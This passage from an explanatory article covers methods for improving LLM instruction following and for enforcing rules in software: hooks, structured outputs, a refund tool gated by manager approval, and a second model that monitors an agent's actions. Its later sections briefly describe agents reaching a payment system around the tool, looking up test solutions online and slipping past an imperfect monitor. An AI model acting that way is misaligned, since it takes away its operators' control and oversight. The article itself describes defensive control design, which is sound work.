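- **Detect and repair.** A judge model lists the instructions that the reply broke, and the model rewrites the reply to fix them.
- **Best of five.** The model writes five revisions, and the judge picks the one that seems to satisfy the most instructions.
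- **Map and reduce.** The model fixes each broken instruction in a separate revision, then merges the revisions into one reply.

Picking the best of five revisions of a draft was the most effective method. It raised the instruction-following rate by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten, where Llama-3.3 70B went from 66% to 70%. It also did better than generating five fresh replies, which supports the idea that fixing a text is easier than satisfying every instruction on the first attempt.

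The judge limits the gain because its verdicts were right only 73% of the time, or nearly three wrong verdicts for a reply with ten instructions. With verifiers in place of the judge, choosing among five revisions raised Llama's follow rate to 75%. Developers should therefore check instructions with a program when they can. The method also adds several model calls to every reply, and a few revisions satisfied the instructions but no longer answered the question (at most 7 of 538 with ten instructions).

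*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* also proposes a conflict score to warn developers that a set of instructions will be hard to follow. For each pair of instructions in a prompt, the model answers the request several times with only those two present. If c(i, j) is how often it breaks at least one of them, then for k instructions

conflict score = (sum of c(i, j) over all i ≠ j) / k

The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten, which the paper presents as a sign that longer lists contain more conflict. But much of the increase comes from the formula. In a list of k instructions, each is paired with k − 1 others, so the score grows with k even if no pair gets harder. Dividing by k − 1 gives 0.24 for two instructions and 0.23 for ten.

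The score also rises when instructions are hard to follow, even if they don't conflict. A model that follows each of two unrelated instructions 88% of the time, about Llama's rate when given two, will break one or both in 23% of replies (1 − 0.88²), which is almost as high as the average score. The interaction measure that Anand and Chattaraj used avoids this problem by subtracting the rate expected from each instruction alone.

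The score can still serve as a warning, whatever it measures. Its correlation with the follow rate after boosting was −0.79 with two instructions, but weakened to −0.37 with ten. A developer can calculate the score before and after adding a line to see whether the line is likely to cause problems.

### Enforcing requirements in software

According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Claude treats CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic directs developers to use a hook if they need to block an action regardless of what Claude decides. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. Hooks can also add text to code. In McMillan's experiments, Claude Code added the required marker comment to roughly two thirds of functions, but a short program that ran after each edit could add it to all of them.

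Software can enforce a format as well. OpenAI advises developers to take the description of the output format out of the prompt and instead use Structured Outputs, a feature that makes a reply fit a structure the developer defines. This can guarantee that a reply has a price field containing a number, but not that the price is correct.

For actions that cost money or destroy data, the usual method is to restrict the tool. Suppose a shop's support agent has the instruction "Never refund more than $200 without a manager's approval", and the model follows it 99.5% of the time. If 2,000 customers a month ask for larger refunds, about ten will get one without approval. To move the limit into code, the developer changes the refund tool so that it works as follows:

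1. The model sends the tool an order number and an amount.
2. The tool adds any earlier refunds on the same order. Otherwise the agent could pay $300 in two parts.
3. If the total is $200 or less, the tool pays.
4. If the total is higher, the tool looks for an approval in a database that only managers can change. A field called "approved" that the model filled in would bring back the original problem.
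5. If there is no approval, the tool pays nothing and returns a message that the request is waiting for a manager.

The prompt should still mention the limit, so that the agent doesn't promise money it can't send. But because the tool enforces approval, the shop doesn't pay if the model misreads the line, loses it in a summary or gives in to a persuasive customer. The prompt also needs fewer reminders. OpenAI warns that repeating "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request permission for safe actions.

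This works only if the code is correct and the agent has no other way to make the payment. An agent that can run any command might reach the payment system without using the refund tool. Khatri faced a similar problem in keeping agents from publishing code or looking up the solutions online. Khatri used measures that did not depend on instructions: cutting off access to GitHub, removing the links to the original projects, blocking the commands for uploading code, taking away the access tokens and deleting the later project history, which contained the answers.

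Developers can also withhold information that the agent would otherwise have to protect. Wu described a system that lets Claude Code query a password-protected monitoring service. Separate software adds the password to each request, so Claude never receives it and can't reveal it.

Code can check whether a refund is over $200, but it can't determine whether a customer's complaint is honest or whether an apology suits the situation. It also can't reliably detect when the agent calls a pending refund approved. A filter that blocked the word "approved" would also block "your refund hasn't been approved yet".

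For decisions like these, Anthropic lets a hook call a Claude model instead of a fixed program. Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar check, in which a separate Sonnet model compares each proposed action with what the user asked for. It can let the agent upload code when the user has requested it and refuse when the user has said not to, which a fixed list of forbidden commands can't do. But the check is also a model following instructions, and Wu said it doesn't catch everything. If an agent breaks an instruction in 1% of sessions and the second model misses a tenth of those cases, the violation goes uncaught in 0.1% of sessions. The share will be higher if both models tend to misread the same situations, which is a particular risk when they come from the same company.
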